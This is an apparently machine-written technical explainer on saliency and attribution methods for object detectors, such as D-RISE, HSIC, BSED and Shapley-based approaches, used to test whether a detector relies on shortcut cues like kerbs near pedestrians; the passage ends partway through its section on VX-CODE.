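# Saliency maps for object detectors as tests of shortcut reliance

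## What a detector outputs and what a saliency map can say about it

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it, each with a name and a position. Almost all current detectors are neural networks trained on large collections of photographs in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. A saliency map, or attribution map, is an image-sized grid of scores for how much each region of an image influenced one of the detector's outputs. It is usually shown as a heatmap over the image.

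Engineers use these maps to look for shortcuts. A detector can rely partly on a kerb, a crossing or a shadow to find a pedestrian, because the pedestrians in its training photographs often appeared with them. It may then miss a person who stands somewhere else. Ordinary test scores will not reveal the problem if the test photographs come from the same streets. A heatmap that highlights the kerb suggests such a shortcut, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the detector computes and what the map measures.

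### From an image to a list of detections

A street image 1280 pixels wide and 720 high might show a pedestrian beside a kerb. The detector outputs a box around the pedestrian, 40 pixels wide and 100 high, with the class label "pedestrian" and a confidence score of 0.85. The box, label and score together make one detection. The box covers 4,000 of the image's 921,600 pixels, about 0.4 per cent.

Four numbers define the box: the coordinates of two opposite corners, or those of the centre plus a width and a height. The detector also computes a score for each class of object it can recognise, and the label is the class with the highest score. Many detectors add an objectness score, which *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) defines as membership of any object class rather than the background. The first YOLO detector, described in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues,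 2015), also included box quality by multiplying the probability that a box holds an object by the overlap between that box and the true one, and then by the class probability. The latest YOLO detector has no separate objectness term; *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an output of class scores and four coordinates for each candidate box. A confidence of 0.85 therefore means slightly different things in different detectors, and explaining it requires knowing how it was computed.

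Behind the pedestrian's one box stand many others. The network turns the image into a coarser grid of features and computes candidate boxes from it, most of them wrong or redundant. These candidates are the proposals. (The word comes from two-stage detectors, but it serves for the other designs too.) A single pedestrian may attract a dozen proposals, each a few pixels off from the next, so the detector needs a measure of when two boxes are near enough the same. That measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

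IoU(A, B) = area shared by A and B ÷ area covered by A and B together

The same shift lowers IoU more for small boxes than for large ones. Two boxes 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, offset horizontally by 4 pixels, share 3,600 pixels and together cover 4,400, so their IoU is 0.82. At an offset of 10 pixels, the IoU falls to 3,000 ÷ 5,000, or 0.60. Two boxes 200 pixels wide around a nearby car would still have an IoU of 0.90 at that offset.

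Non-maximum suppression, the usual way to remove duplicates, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats this on the remaining boxes. A threshold of 0.7 deletes the copy 4 pixels away but keeps the one 10 pixels away. The detector also discards boxes below a minimum confidence score, and the boxes left are the detections.

Detectors fall into three families. A two-stage detector first selects regions likely to contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. In Faster R-CNN, the standard example, a 1000 by 600 pixel image starts with about 20,000 reference boxes. Removing duplicates leaves roughly 2,000 proposals, and the second stage can work with only the best 300.

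A one-stage detector saves time by predicting classes and boxes over the whole grid at once, without a separate selection step. YOLO26 can do this in two ways. One produces 8,400 candidates and then removes duplicates. The other learns to give a single box per object, so it needs no duplicate removal, and it produces at most 300 detections.

Transformer detectors rely on attention, which lets each part of the input draw information from every other part. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, which uses a fixed set of learned vectors called object queries. For each query, DETR outputs either one box with a class or "no object". Training pairs every true object with exactly one query, so DETR has no duplicate-removal step either.

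### Why the box does not show what the detector used

The architecture gives no reason to believe that the box marks the region the detector relied on. If it did, a saliency map for the detector would be redundant.

Each unit in a convolutional network can be affected by any pixel within a limited region of the input, called its receptive field. Pixels outside that region cannot affect it (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017, *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). For the part of Faster R-CNN that makes proposals, Ren and colleagues report a receptive field 171 or 228 pixels across, depending on the underlying network, in images rescaled to 600 pixels on the shorter side. At that scale the pedestrian measures about 33 by 83 pixels. A 228-pixel square centred on the pedestrian has almost nineteen times the area of the box, and the kerb lies well inside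 it. The second stage crops the box from the feature grid rather than from the photograph, so the cropped features already carry information from beyond the box's edges.

Influence within a receptive field is uneven. Luo and colleagues proved for simplified networks that it falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. They also proved that the portion with any real influence becomes a smaller fraction of the field as layers are added, although they saw that portion grow during training. The kerb at the pedestrian's feet is therefore more likely to affect the detection than a shopfront near the edge of the field. Other designs, such as the original YOLO and DETR, have no such edge, because YOLO predicted every box from features of the entire image and DETR's attention gives it the whole image as context.

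A detector that can use pixels outside the box does not necessarily do so. The best-known example of one that does involves kitchen sinks. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) presented D-RISE, which makes a map by hiding random parts of the image. They found that the tap helped a detector locate the sink, although the tap lay clearly outside the box. When they averaged the maps over many sinks, high scores again appeared above the box. They realised only then that the people who labelled the training images had not counted the tap as part of the sink. The detector had learned to use taps because they sit above sinks in most photographs.

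The sink example depends as much on whether the labelling convention counts a tap as part of a sink as it does on the detector. The same difficulty affects any claim about an object's surroundings, meaning everything in the image outside the object. Some of those surroundings lie inside the object's box, because a box only roughly fits the object. The pedestrian's box of 40 by 100 pixels, for example, also contains pavement between the legs and background on either side of the head.

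### Useful context and harmful shortcuts

A detector should make some use of an object's surroundings. Suppose a pedestrian is far down the road, half hidden by a parked van, and the camera records little more than a head and a shoulder, too few pixels to identify a person on their own. The pavement and the van indicate how large a person would appear at that distance and where one could be standing. A detector that uses this information may pick out the pedestrian in time for the car to brake.

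Several papers support this use of context. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016), an analysis of detectors' mistakes, concluded that finding small objects requires all the available pixels, including those around the object. *Context in object detection* (2025), a literature review, adds that knowing where an object is likely to be narrows the search. According to *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* (2024), models can learn to rely on the background when something blocks the object or the image is poor. Redmon and colleagues reported that YOLO mistook background for an object less than half as often as Fast R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, and attributed this to YOLO's use of the whole image. Their explanation is plausible, but other differences between the two systems could also contribute.

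A shortcut is a cue that predicts the object in the training data but may not accompany it in use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) applies the word to the decision rule built on such a cue, which performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions where the intended solution would still work. Its stock example is a network that recognises cows on grassland but fails on a cow at the beach, because it had learned to predict "cow" from grass. A network may also report objects that are absent, such as a herd of grazing sheep on an empty green hillside.

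In a hypothetical driving equivalent, all the training footage comes from city centres, where nearly every pedestrian is within a metre or two of a kerb. The detector learns to raise a pedestrian's score when a kerb is nearby. When a driver climbs out of a broken-down car on a country road without kerbs, the score doesn't get that increase, and the detection drops below the confidence threshold.

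The kerb is a harmful cue here but might be a helpful one in town, so its pixels alone can't show whether it is context or a shortcut. To decide, one has to know whether kerbs will континue to appear with pedestrians wherever the car drives, which is a fact about roads, and how much of the detection would remain without the kerb. The second is a question of reliance. A detector relies on a cue if its output changes when the cue changes and the rest of the image stays fixed.

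Detectors often rely on an object's surroundings, sometimes strongly. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five current detectors from all three families on photographs of a single object, with the background replaced by natural scenes that held no other detectable object. The number of missed objects rose by 90 to 227 per cent, depending on the detector. The surroundings seem to affect whether a box appears at all, and lower confidence explained little of the loss. On the least fitting backgrounds, the share of objects with at least one proposal at an IoU of 0.5 or more fell by 22.5 per cent, while the confidence of the remaining proposals fell by only 3.3 per cent.

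These results call for some caution because detection also suffered on the best-fitting backgrounds, where the usual cues should have been present. Zlotnikov and colleagues suspect that a pasted object fits its background poorly in subtler ways, such as lighting, scale or position. But they found a weaker form of the same pattern in unedited photographs, so pasting can't explain all of it. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of recognition against mismatched backgrounds, observes that researchers often frame such drops as shortcut learning. That label goes beyond the measurement, because a drop shows only that the model relies on a cue, which may be harmless if the cue is always present in use.

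### Why a detector needs its own kind of map

Researchers first developed saliency maps for image classifiers, which assign one set of class scores to the whole picture. *Explaining What Machines See*, a survey by Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), reports that work on explaining detectors remains scarce by comparison. A saliency map for a classifier explains a single number, such as the score for "cow", but a detector has no obvious single number to explain. With 80 classes, YOLO26's 8,400 candidates amount to more than 700,000 output values for one image.

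After picking out the pedestrian's detection, an engineer still has to explain both its class and its location, which can have different causes. The kerb might raise the score for "pedestrian", or it might help the detector place the lower edge of the box, where the feet meet the ground, without changing the class score. A saliency map of the class score would miss the second effect.

Classifier methods can also fail to single out one detection. When Petsiuk and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which builds a map from a network's internal activations and gradients, to one class score of a YOLO detector, the map highlighted all the objects of similar classes. In a street scene, that would mean every pedestrian. Methods that alter the image have a different problem. The detector's proposals change with the image, so the altered version may have no box with exactly the old coordinates, and the method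 needs a rule for matching a new proposal to the old detection.

A saliency map can also be correct but useless. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) point out in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* that maps for detectors often just resemble the predicted box. A map that highlights a rectangle of 40 by 100 pixels on top of a pedestrian adds little to the box itself. For someone looking for shortcuts, the interesting part is whatever the map highlights outside the box.

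### Three questions about one detection

Suppose that the map for the pedestrian does show a bright strip to the left of the box, along the kerb. An engineer might now ask three things:

1. Where does the influence lie?
2. What feature lies there?
3. Would the detector fail without it?

A saliency map directly answers only the first question, and only if the method that made it is sound. It shows where the bright strip is but not which feature the strip reflects. That could be the edge of the kerb, the change from asphalt to paving, or the pedestrian's own shadow falling across both, and each would require a different remedy. The map doesn't directly answer the third question either, because it describes a detection that succeeded with the kerb in place. Masking methods hide parts of the image, but they average over thousands of random patterns rather than removing only the kerb. The third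 question is the most important one for a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Dreyer and colleagues addressed all three questions in one example. They examined a YOLO detector's detections of frisbees with a method that produces a separate heatmap for each learned feature. Some of the influence lay outside the frisbee's box and came from dog features, which answers the first two questions. To answer the third, they painted the dog out of a photograph and ran the detector again, and it missed the frisbee. One photograph cannot show how often this happens. When they instead switched off the dog features inside the network, across images that contained both a dog and a frisbee, the raw score for "frisbee" fell by only about 6 per cent, which would eliminate a borderline detection but not a confident one.

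## Making a map by hiding parts of the image

The simplest way to check whether part of an image influenced a detection is to cover it and run the detector again. If the pedestrian's confidence score drops from 0.85 to 0.60 when a grey patch covers the kerb, the kerb probably mattered. Early masking methods slid a blank square across the image and recorded the drop in score at each position. This works poorly when two cues can replace each other. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) gives the example of a face, where covering an eye or the mouth may barely lower a classifier's score, but covering both may lower it a lot.

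*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) therefore hides many regions at once, in random combinations. It runs an image classifier on thousands of randomly masked copies of one image and scores each pixel by the classifier's average output over the copies in which that pixel stayed visible. D-RISE adapts this to object detectors, and is the method Petsiuk and colleagues used to find that a detector used taps to locate sinks. It needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, so it also works on a supplier's detector whose internals are secret.

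### How D-RISE builds a map

D-RISE starts from a small grid, usually 16 by 16 cells, and makes each cell visible with probability p and hidden otherwise. It enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, blending between neighbouring cells, and cuts out an image-sized mask at a random offset. For the 1280 by 720 street image, each cell becomes 80 pixels wide and 45 high. Multiplying the image by the mask leaves some areas intact, blacks out others and dims the transitions between them.

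Petsiuk and colleagues gave two reasons for not hiding each pixel independently in RISE, although that would be simpler. Small scattered changes to pixels can sharply change a network's output, and there would be far too many possible masks to sample well. The street image would have 2 to the power of 921,600 possible masks.

The next step is to describe the detection as a list of numbers, the detection vector. It holds the corners of the box, an objectness score and a probability for each class. For the detection under study, D-RISE sets objectness to 1, the probability of "pedestrian" to 1 and all other class probabilities to 0. Every proposal that the detector makes on a masked image has a vector of the same form, and the similarity between the target t and a proposal j is a product of three factors:

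s(t, j) = IoU(box t, box j) × cosine(classes t, classes j) × objectness j

The cosine is 1 when two lists of class probabilities have the same proportions and 0 when they have no class in common. Suppose a proposal lies 4 pixels to one side of the original box, which gives an IoU of 0.82. Its class probabilities are 0.6 for pedestrian, 0.3 for cyclist and 0.1 for car, which gives a cosine of 0.88, and its objectness is 0.7. The similarity is then 0.82 × 0.88 × 0.7, or 0.51. Because the factors are multiplied, one low value makes the whole score low. A box in the right place with the wrong label therefore gets a low score, and so does a correctly labelled box around a different pedestrian. For detectors without an objectness score, such as Faster R-CNN, the similarity is just the IoU times the cosine.

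Each masked image produces many proposals, and D-RISE keeps only the highest similarity among them. This is its rule for matching new proposals to the old detection. The maximum becomes the weight w of that mask M, and the map is the weighted sum of all N masks:

map = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + w_N M_N

Masks that preserved the detection have large weights, so the regions visible in them get high totals. The masks don't depend on the target, so one set of detector runs is enough to make a map for every detection in the image.

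### Why an irrelevant region gets a positive score

An example with two regions shows what these totals mean. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 when the pedestrian and the kerb are both visible, 0.6 with the pedestrian alone, 0.1 with the kerb alone and 0 with neither. If D-RISE tries each of the four masks once, the pedestrian is visible in two of them, so its raw sum is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. The kerb's raw sum is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. On a heatmap, the kerb would look almost two-thirds as important as the pedestrian.

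The total overstates the kerb's importance because most of it comes from a mask in which the pedestrian is visible too. A fairer measure subtracts the average similarity when the region is hidden from the average when it is visible. This gives 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 for the pedestrian and 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 for the kerb, less than a quarter as much.

Adding a patch of sky that has no effect on the detector gives eight possible masks. Each of the four similarities then occurs twice, once with the sky visible and once with it hidden.

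| Region | Raw sum | Average when visible | Average when hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Kerb | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Sky | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |

The sky's raw score is more than half the pedestrian's, although hiding the sky changes nothing. Every region gets this offset, which equals the average similarity over all masks. In general,

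average when visible = average over all masks + (1 − p) × difference

A raw D-RISE map is therefore positive nearly everywhere. The ranking of its regions shows only roughly which ones the model relied on, although Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad write in their survey that the map indicates them clearly. The offset matters even more for totals. If every pixel outside the pedestrian's box scored 0.375 and every pixel inside it scored 0.70, the box would hold only 0.8 per cent of the map's total score, because it covers so little of the image. An engineer could easily mistake that for evidence that the model relied heavily on the surroundings.

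Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, ran into the offset with RISE. One of their maps ranged from 0.016 to 0.023 and another from 0.375 to 0.550, so no fixed threshold could separate important pixels from irrelevant ones. They switched to the visible-minus-hidden difference and proved that it gives exactly zero to a pixel whose masking never changes the output. A negative value has a meaning too: hiding the pixel raised the score. The correction needs no extra detector runs, only a different weighting of the same masks:

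difference ≈ average over all masks of w × (M − p) ÷ (p × (1 − p))

They tested it on classifiers, but the algebra is the same when w is a D-RISE similarity. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a mathematical comparison of methods that work by hiding inputs, connects it to an older idea. With p at 0.5, the difference is the Banzhaf value, which measures a player's influence in a voting game, whereas RISE ignores the masks in which the region is hidden. (The Shapley value, a close relative, is the basis of other maps.)

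The corrected score for the kerb, 0.15, is still only an average. The kerb adds 0.2 when the pedestrian is visible and 0.1 when the pedestrian is hidden, but the map doesn't show this difference. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) identifies this as the remaining weakness of masking methods in general, since they usually reduce everything to one score per region.

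### Choosing the settings

Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 masks for most of their maps to balance computation against visual quality. In the toy example, the similarities have a standard deviation of about 0.33, so the chance error in the visible-minus-hidden difference for an irrelevant region is about 2 × 0.33 ÷ √N, or 0.01 with 5,000 masks and 0.03 with 500. The kerb's 0.15 would stand out in either case, but an effect of 0.03 would be hard to distinguish from chance error with 500 masks. In *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024), Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues varied the number of masks for images of a person working beside a robot arm. They removed the pixels that each map ranked highest and measured how well the detection survived, so a lower score means a better map. The score fell from 0.070 with 500 masks to 0.044 with 5,000 and 0.039 with 10,000.

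A finer grid shows more detail but needs more masks, because it splits the pedestrian among more cells, each with a smaller effect, while the random error per cell stays the same. When Petsiuk and colleagues went from a 16 by 16 grid to 30 by 30, their maps had more speckle. RISE used 7 by 7 cells for small classifier images, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) runs RISE with 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid. These grids are too coarse to separate a person from the pavement in a street scene.

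The share of the image that stays visible, p, changes the result as well as its precision. The usual value is 0.5, but Andres and colleagues used 0.25. In the toy example, the kerb's effect is 0.2 with the pedestrian visible and 0.1 without, so its expected difference is 0.125 at p = 0.25 and 0.19 at p = 0.9. Maps of the same detection made with different values of p therefore measure slightly different things. A high p keeps the test close to the original photograph, but many masks then hide little of importance.

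The fill colour is easy to overlook because programmers often set it by accident. Multiplying an ordinary image by zero gives black, but many networks first shift the pixel values so that zero stands for the average colour of the training images. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that masking after this step silently uses whatever colour zero then represents. Black is a poor fill for testing whether a detector relies on a shadow, because the shadow is already dark. Blacking it out hardly changes the image, so the map will show little influence there even if the detector depends on it. Repeating the map with a second fill colour is an easy way to check for this problem.

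D-RISE is also slow. With 5,000 masks on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre graphics processor, it took about 70 seconds per image for the one-stage detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, or about 19 and 47 hours for a thousand test images. This is acceptable for an offline audit but far too slow for use in a moving car. *G-CAME* (2023), which presents a competing method, criticises the running time and adds that masking methods can give several explanations for one object. A report that omits the settings, the fill colour and the random seed can't be reproduced.

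### Explaining an object the detector missed

An engineer can also create the target vector by drawing a box around an object that the detector missed and labeling it. The map then shows which parts of the image bring any proposal closest to that box. Gradient methods trace an output back through the network, so they have no output to start from when the detector misses the object.

Petsiuk and colleagues made such a map for a backpack that their detector had missed. The map highlighted the straps, so the detector responded to part of the backpack even though it did not report one. They suggest that such a failure probably arises late in the process, for instance when non-maximum suppression deletes the box. A map with no relevant region would instead suggest that the detector had never learned the necessary features. Both explanations are hypotheses to check against the detector's unfiltered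 proposals, which would show whether a backpack box existed and what happened to it. The absolute similarities are also worth checking, because if they are all close to zero, a display that stretches every map from blue to red will turn noise into bright spots.

The same freedom lets researchers compare a wrong detection with the right one. When the detector labelled a television as a microwave, Petsiuk and colleagues made a map for each label and subtracted one from the other, which traced the error to the objects around the television. In another image, an umbrella's handle had stretched the predicted box.

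When a detector misses an object because a shortcut cue is absent, hiding parts of the image can't reveal that cue. A map for the driver missed on the country road may show that the head and shoulders gave some support for a detection. It can't show that a kerb would have added enough support, because the image has no kerb to hide. Evidence about kerbs has to come from images that contain them, or from adding a kerb to an image.

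### Where the maps go wrong

Speckle is the most visible fault in these maps. Petsiuk and colleagues show RISE maps that highlight the right features but also contain background noise, which they attribute partly to the limited number of masks. A bright spot of noise on the pavement looks just like one caused by a small shortcut. Making the map again with new random masks helps to tell them apart, since only a real effect will stay in the same place.

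Repeating the masking does not help when the cells are too large. A distant pedestrian 12 pixels wide and 30 high covers a tenth of an 80 by 45 pixel cell. Any mask that hides the person also hides or dims the nearby kerb, so both receive almost the same score. Even the 30 by 30 grid has cells 42 pixels wide. The smooth blending between cells spreads influence further. If only one pixel mattered, and the score fell in proportion as that pixel dimmed, a pixel a full cell away would show about a quarter of the first pixel's effect. A bright strip just outside a small box may therefore be only blur, and it should extend clearly beyond one cell before anyone treats it as a sign of context.

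Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection*, measured how well D-RISE works on objects of different sizes when its settings stay fixed. The share of the map's total that fell inside the box was 55.57 per cent for large objects, 26.89 per cent for medium ones and 0.06 per cent for small ones. The last figure is probably a mistake, because their other scores imply that about five objects in six were small, and the three shares could not then average to the 11.17 per cent they report overall. A decline for smaller objects is still to be expected, partly because a small box covers less of the offset. They also note that tuning the grid for each object is hard, because nobody knows beforehand how large the relevant features are.

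A street scene with half its area blacked out resembles nothing in the training data, so if the similarity falls, the cause may be the loss of the kerb or the strangeness of the image. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) proposes RISE+, a variant that weights each mask partly by how closely the masked image resembles normal data. This reduces the influence of the oddest images, but the rest are still artificial.

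The similarity score also has a weakness when the detector has only one class. The cosine compares only the proportions between class scores, and a list with a single positive number always has the same proportions, so a pedestrian score of 0.01 counts as much as one of 0.9. If the detector has no objectness score either, as with YOLO26, only the IoU remains. The weight then depends on whether any of thousands of proposals, however low its score, lies in the right place. Hiding a cue could halve the detection's confidence without changing the map. Even with many classes, the cosine misses a fall that lowers all the class scores by the same proportion.

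Multiplying the IoU by the proposal's confidence avoids this. The standard software for YOLOv8 returned only the top class and its score for each box, so Andres and colleagues couldn't compute a cosine and used this product instead. Their formula does not compare labels, however, so a proposal of another class in the same place would count in full. For a detector with several classes, the confidence should be that of the target class.

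### Variants that change the masks

Truong and colleagues proposed D-CLOSE, which replaces the square cells with superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. Superpixel edges tend to follow object edges, so a mask can hide a kerb without also hiding half a leg. D-CLOSE segments the image at five levels of detail, from 150 patches to 2,400, and uses 800 masks per level. At each level it also divides the weighted sum by a density map, which records how often each pixel was visible. Without this step, as in plain D-RISE, a pixel that is visible more often gets a higher total for that reason alone.

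The five maps are then combined through a chain of additions and multiplications that favours regions with high scores at every level. In tests on everyday photographs, the share of the map inside the box rose from 11.17 per cent with D-RISE to 35.45 per cent, and the time per object fell from 99 to 70 seconds. The chain produced most of the gain in share, which was only 13.42 per cent without it. Adding the chain barely changed the combined faithfulness score, which went from 87.35 to 88.14 per cent.

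That step makes the map cleaner partly by suppressing weaker influences, including the shortcuts an engineer may be looking for. Suppose the pedestrian scores 1 and the kerb 0.5 at each of the five levels. The published formula gives the pedestrian 5 and the kerb 0.5, so a cue half as strong appears a tenth as strong. The separate density-corrected maps for each level are a better basis for measuring reliance.

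D-MFPP, from Andres and colleagues, also uses superpixels at several scales but otherwise follows D-RISE, with their reduced similarity score. It is meant to produce usable maps from fewer masks. On the human-robot images, it scored 0.051 in the pixel-removal test with 500 masks, against 0.070 for D-RISE (lower is better). With 1,000 masks D-RISE did better, scoring 0.052 against 0.068, and with 5,000 it was still slightly ahead. Superpixels can group relevant and irrelevant pixels together, which may explain why D-MFPP loses its advantage with more masks. The evidence is limited because one dataset had 18 test images and the other had only seven images, which were used for both training and testing.

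### Variants that reduce the cost

*Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly, 2024) introduces IncX, a tool that avoids most of the masking for video. IncX runs D-RISE on the first frame, follows each box with a standard tracking algorithm, and moves and stretches the old map along with the box. On one driving dataset, this cut the time for Faster R-CNN from 171 seconds to 1.06 seconds. Across twelve combinations of dataset and detector, the speedup ranged from about 6 to 160 times and exceeded a hundred in only one, although the paper describes it as two orders of magnitude in most cases.

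The moved maps correlated well with fresh D-RISE maps, at 0.82 to 0.96, but the fresh maps used only a 4 by 4 grid, with 1,000 masks. In a 1280 by 720 frame, each cell would be 320 by 180 pixels, fourteen times the area of the pedestrian's box. We can learn little about a kerb from agreement between maps this blurred.

IncX also assumes that the object is rigid and does not rotate, which fits a car better than a person walking. A bigger obstacle is that it moves saliency in the surroundings along with the object. When a pedestrian steps off the kerb and crosses the road, the kerb's bright strip on the map moves with them, so the map cannot show that the detector has lost a cue or picked up a new one. On every frame, IncX does find a set of pixels that is enough for the detection when everything else is hidden, but other pixels may matter too.

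Novello and colleagues instead get more information from each masked image. They use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, a statistical measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. For each patch, the method goes through all pairs of masks and compares two things: whether the patch was in the same state in both, and how close the detector's scores were. If masks that agree on the patch also tend to give similar scores, the patch matters. With n masks, the estimate is

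HSIC ≈ trace(K H L H) ÷ (n − 1)²

where K holds the agreements on the patch, L holds the similarities between scores, and H subtracts the averages. With suitable choices of K and L, the true value is zero only if the patch and the score are independent, so there is no offset like the one in RISE.

On a thousand images with YOLOv4, HSIC took 34 seconds per image, against 155 for D-RISE with 5,000 masks. HSIC scored better on faithfulness when Novello and colleagues added the highest-ranked pixels to a blank image (0.658 against 0.634, higher is better), but worse when they removed those pixels from the full image (0.088 against 0.074, lower is better). In one photograph, the detector had labelled a zebra as a cat, and the HSIC map highlighted a real cat in the corner. D-RISE did not highlight the cat, even with many masks and several grid sizes.

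HSIC has no sign, which is a drawback when looking for shortcuts. A kerb that raises the pedestrian's score and a reflection that lowers it can get the same value, so an engineer needs the visible-minus-hidden difference to tell them apart. The method can also score the interaction between two patches by subtracting their separate values from their joint value. In a classifier's image of a puma, the left and right whiskers scored 9.2 as a pair, more than the best single patch at 8.2. Novello and colleagues picked that image because it showed the effect well, and many other images had no significant interactions.

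## Crediting object and surroundings when they work together

An object and its surroundings can each be enough to produce the same detection. Suppose the similarity to the pedestrian's original detection is 0.8 when only the pedestrian is visible, 0.8 when only the kerb is visible, and 0.8 when both are. Hiding either region alone doesn't change the similarity, so a test that hides one region at a time would give both a score of zero, yet this detector might report a pedestrian on an empty pavement.

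Random masks avoid the zeros because some of them hide both regions. The visible-minus-hidden difference is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for each region. If the detector instead needs both regions and finds nothing with only one, the difference is also 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 for each region. The two maps would look the same, although removing the kerb would leave the detection unchanged in the first case and eliminate it in the second. To tell these cases apart, an engineer has to measure how the regions combine.

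### Shapley values and interactions

Game theory offers a way to do this, with image regions as the players and the similarity as what they earn together. Imagine uncovering the regions one at a time in a random order and crediting each with the rise in similarity when it appears. A region's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φ(i) = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

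Here v(S) is the similarity when only the regions in S are visible, n is the number of regions, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out region i. The factorials give the share of orderings of the regions in which exactly those in S come before i.

In the previous section's example, the similarity was 0.8 with both regions, 0.6 with the pedestrian alone, 0.1 with the kerb alone and 0 with neither. The pedestrian adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 if it comes after the kerb, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.65. The kerb adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 if it comes after the pedestrian, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.8, the similarity with both regions.

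The interaction of two regions measures what they gain or lose by appearing together. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, use a definition that treats the pair as a single region, takes its Shapley value, and subtracts the value that each has when the other is absent. With only two regions, this comes to

I = v(both) − v(pedestrian) − v(kerb) + v(neither)

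The interaction is positive when the two regions contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions, and negative when their contributions overlap, so that the second region adds less once the first is present. In the table, the similarity with neither region present is always 0.

| What the detector uses | Both | Pedestrian only | Kerb only | Shapley value, pedestrian | Shapley value, kerb | Interaction |
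|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the pedestrian | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Either is enough | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Both are needed | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

An engineer who already suspects the kerb can outline the two regions and fill in such a row with four runs of the detector, hiding neither region, each one alone, and both together. The score with both hidden may be above zero, because the rest of the scene stays visible. Testing every combination of ten regions would take 1,024 runs, and testing every combination of the 256 patches in a 16 by 16 grid would take 2 to the power of 256, so a search for unknown shortcuts has to approximate.

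Shapley values also depend on how finely the grid divides the image. Suppose either region is enough and the grid cuts the kerb into three patches, each sufficient on its own. The 0.8 is now split equally among the pedestrian and the three patches. The pedestrian's value falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the kerb's total rises from 0.4 to 0.6, although the detector has not changed.

### Approximating Shapley values with BSED

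*BSED* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2023) estimates Shapley values for detectors from random masks. It fills hidden areas with black and scores each masked image with a similarity measure modelled on D-RISE's. To get a patch's exact Shapley value, one would take the average gain from adding the patch at each level of visibility, from almost nothing else visible to almost everything, and then average across the levels. Neighbouring levels give similar gains, so BSED samples only a few. With four levels, for example, its masks would leave 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the image visible.

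At each level, it computes the visible-minus-hidden difference for every patch, replacing p with the actual share of masks that left the patch visible. It then averages each patch's differences over the levels. For the detector that mostly uses the pedestrian, the kerb's differences at the four levels are 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18, which average to 0.15, the exact Shapley value.

BSED thus removes the need to choose one value of p. Kuroki and Yamasaki criticise D-RISE because its maps change with that choice. BSED's values also have a usable scale, because exact Shapley values sum to the difference in similarity between the full image and a black one, although an approximation may miss that total slightly. But BSED still gives each patch a single number, so it can't distinguish a detector that depends on the kerb from one that uses the kerb only as a backup.

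### Building up the image with VX-CODE

Regions with high individual scores don't necessarily make a good set. Sumiyasu and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about adding up the numbers on a page, counting repeated ones only once. If the page holds 9, 9, 3 and 1, the Shapley values are 4.5, 4.5, 3 and 1. Picking the two highest gives two nines and a total of 9, whereas picking one nine and then the number that adds most gives 12. Their method for image classifiers, MoXI, chooses patches by what each adds to those already chosen.

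Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, extend this idea to detectors. Their method, VX-CODE, builds up an image as follows:

1. Divide the image into 8 by 8 patches if the detection's box fills more than a fifth of it, 24 by 24 if the box fills 1 per cent or less, and 16 by 16 otherwise.
2. Black out everything, then uncover each patch in turn and compute a reward, which is the D-RISE similarity without the objectness factor. Keep the patch with the highest reward.
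3. Try each remaining patch alongside those already visible, keep the best one, and repeat.

This procedure is called insertion. Deletion instead starts from the full image and, at each step, blacks out the patch whose removal lowers the reward most. Both are greedy searches, since they choose the best next step and never revisit that choice.

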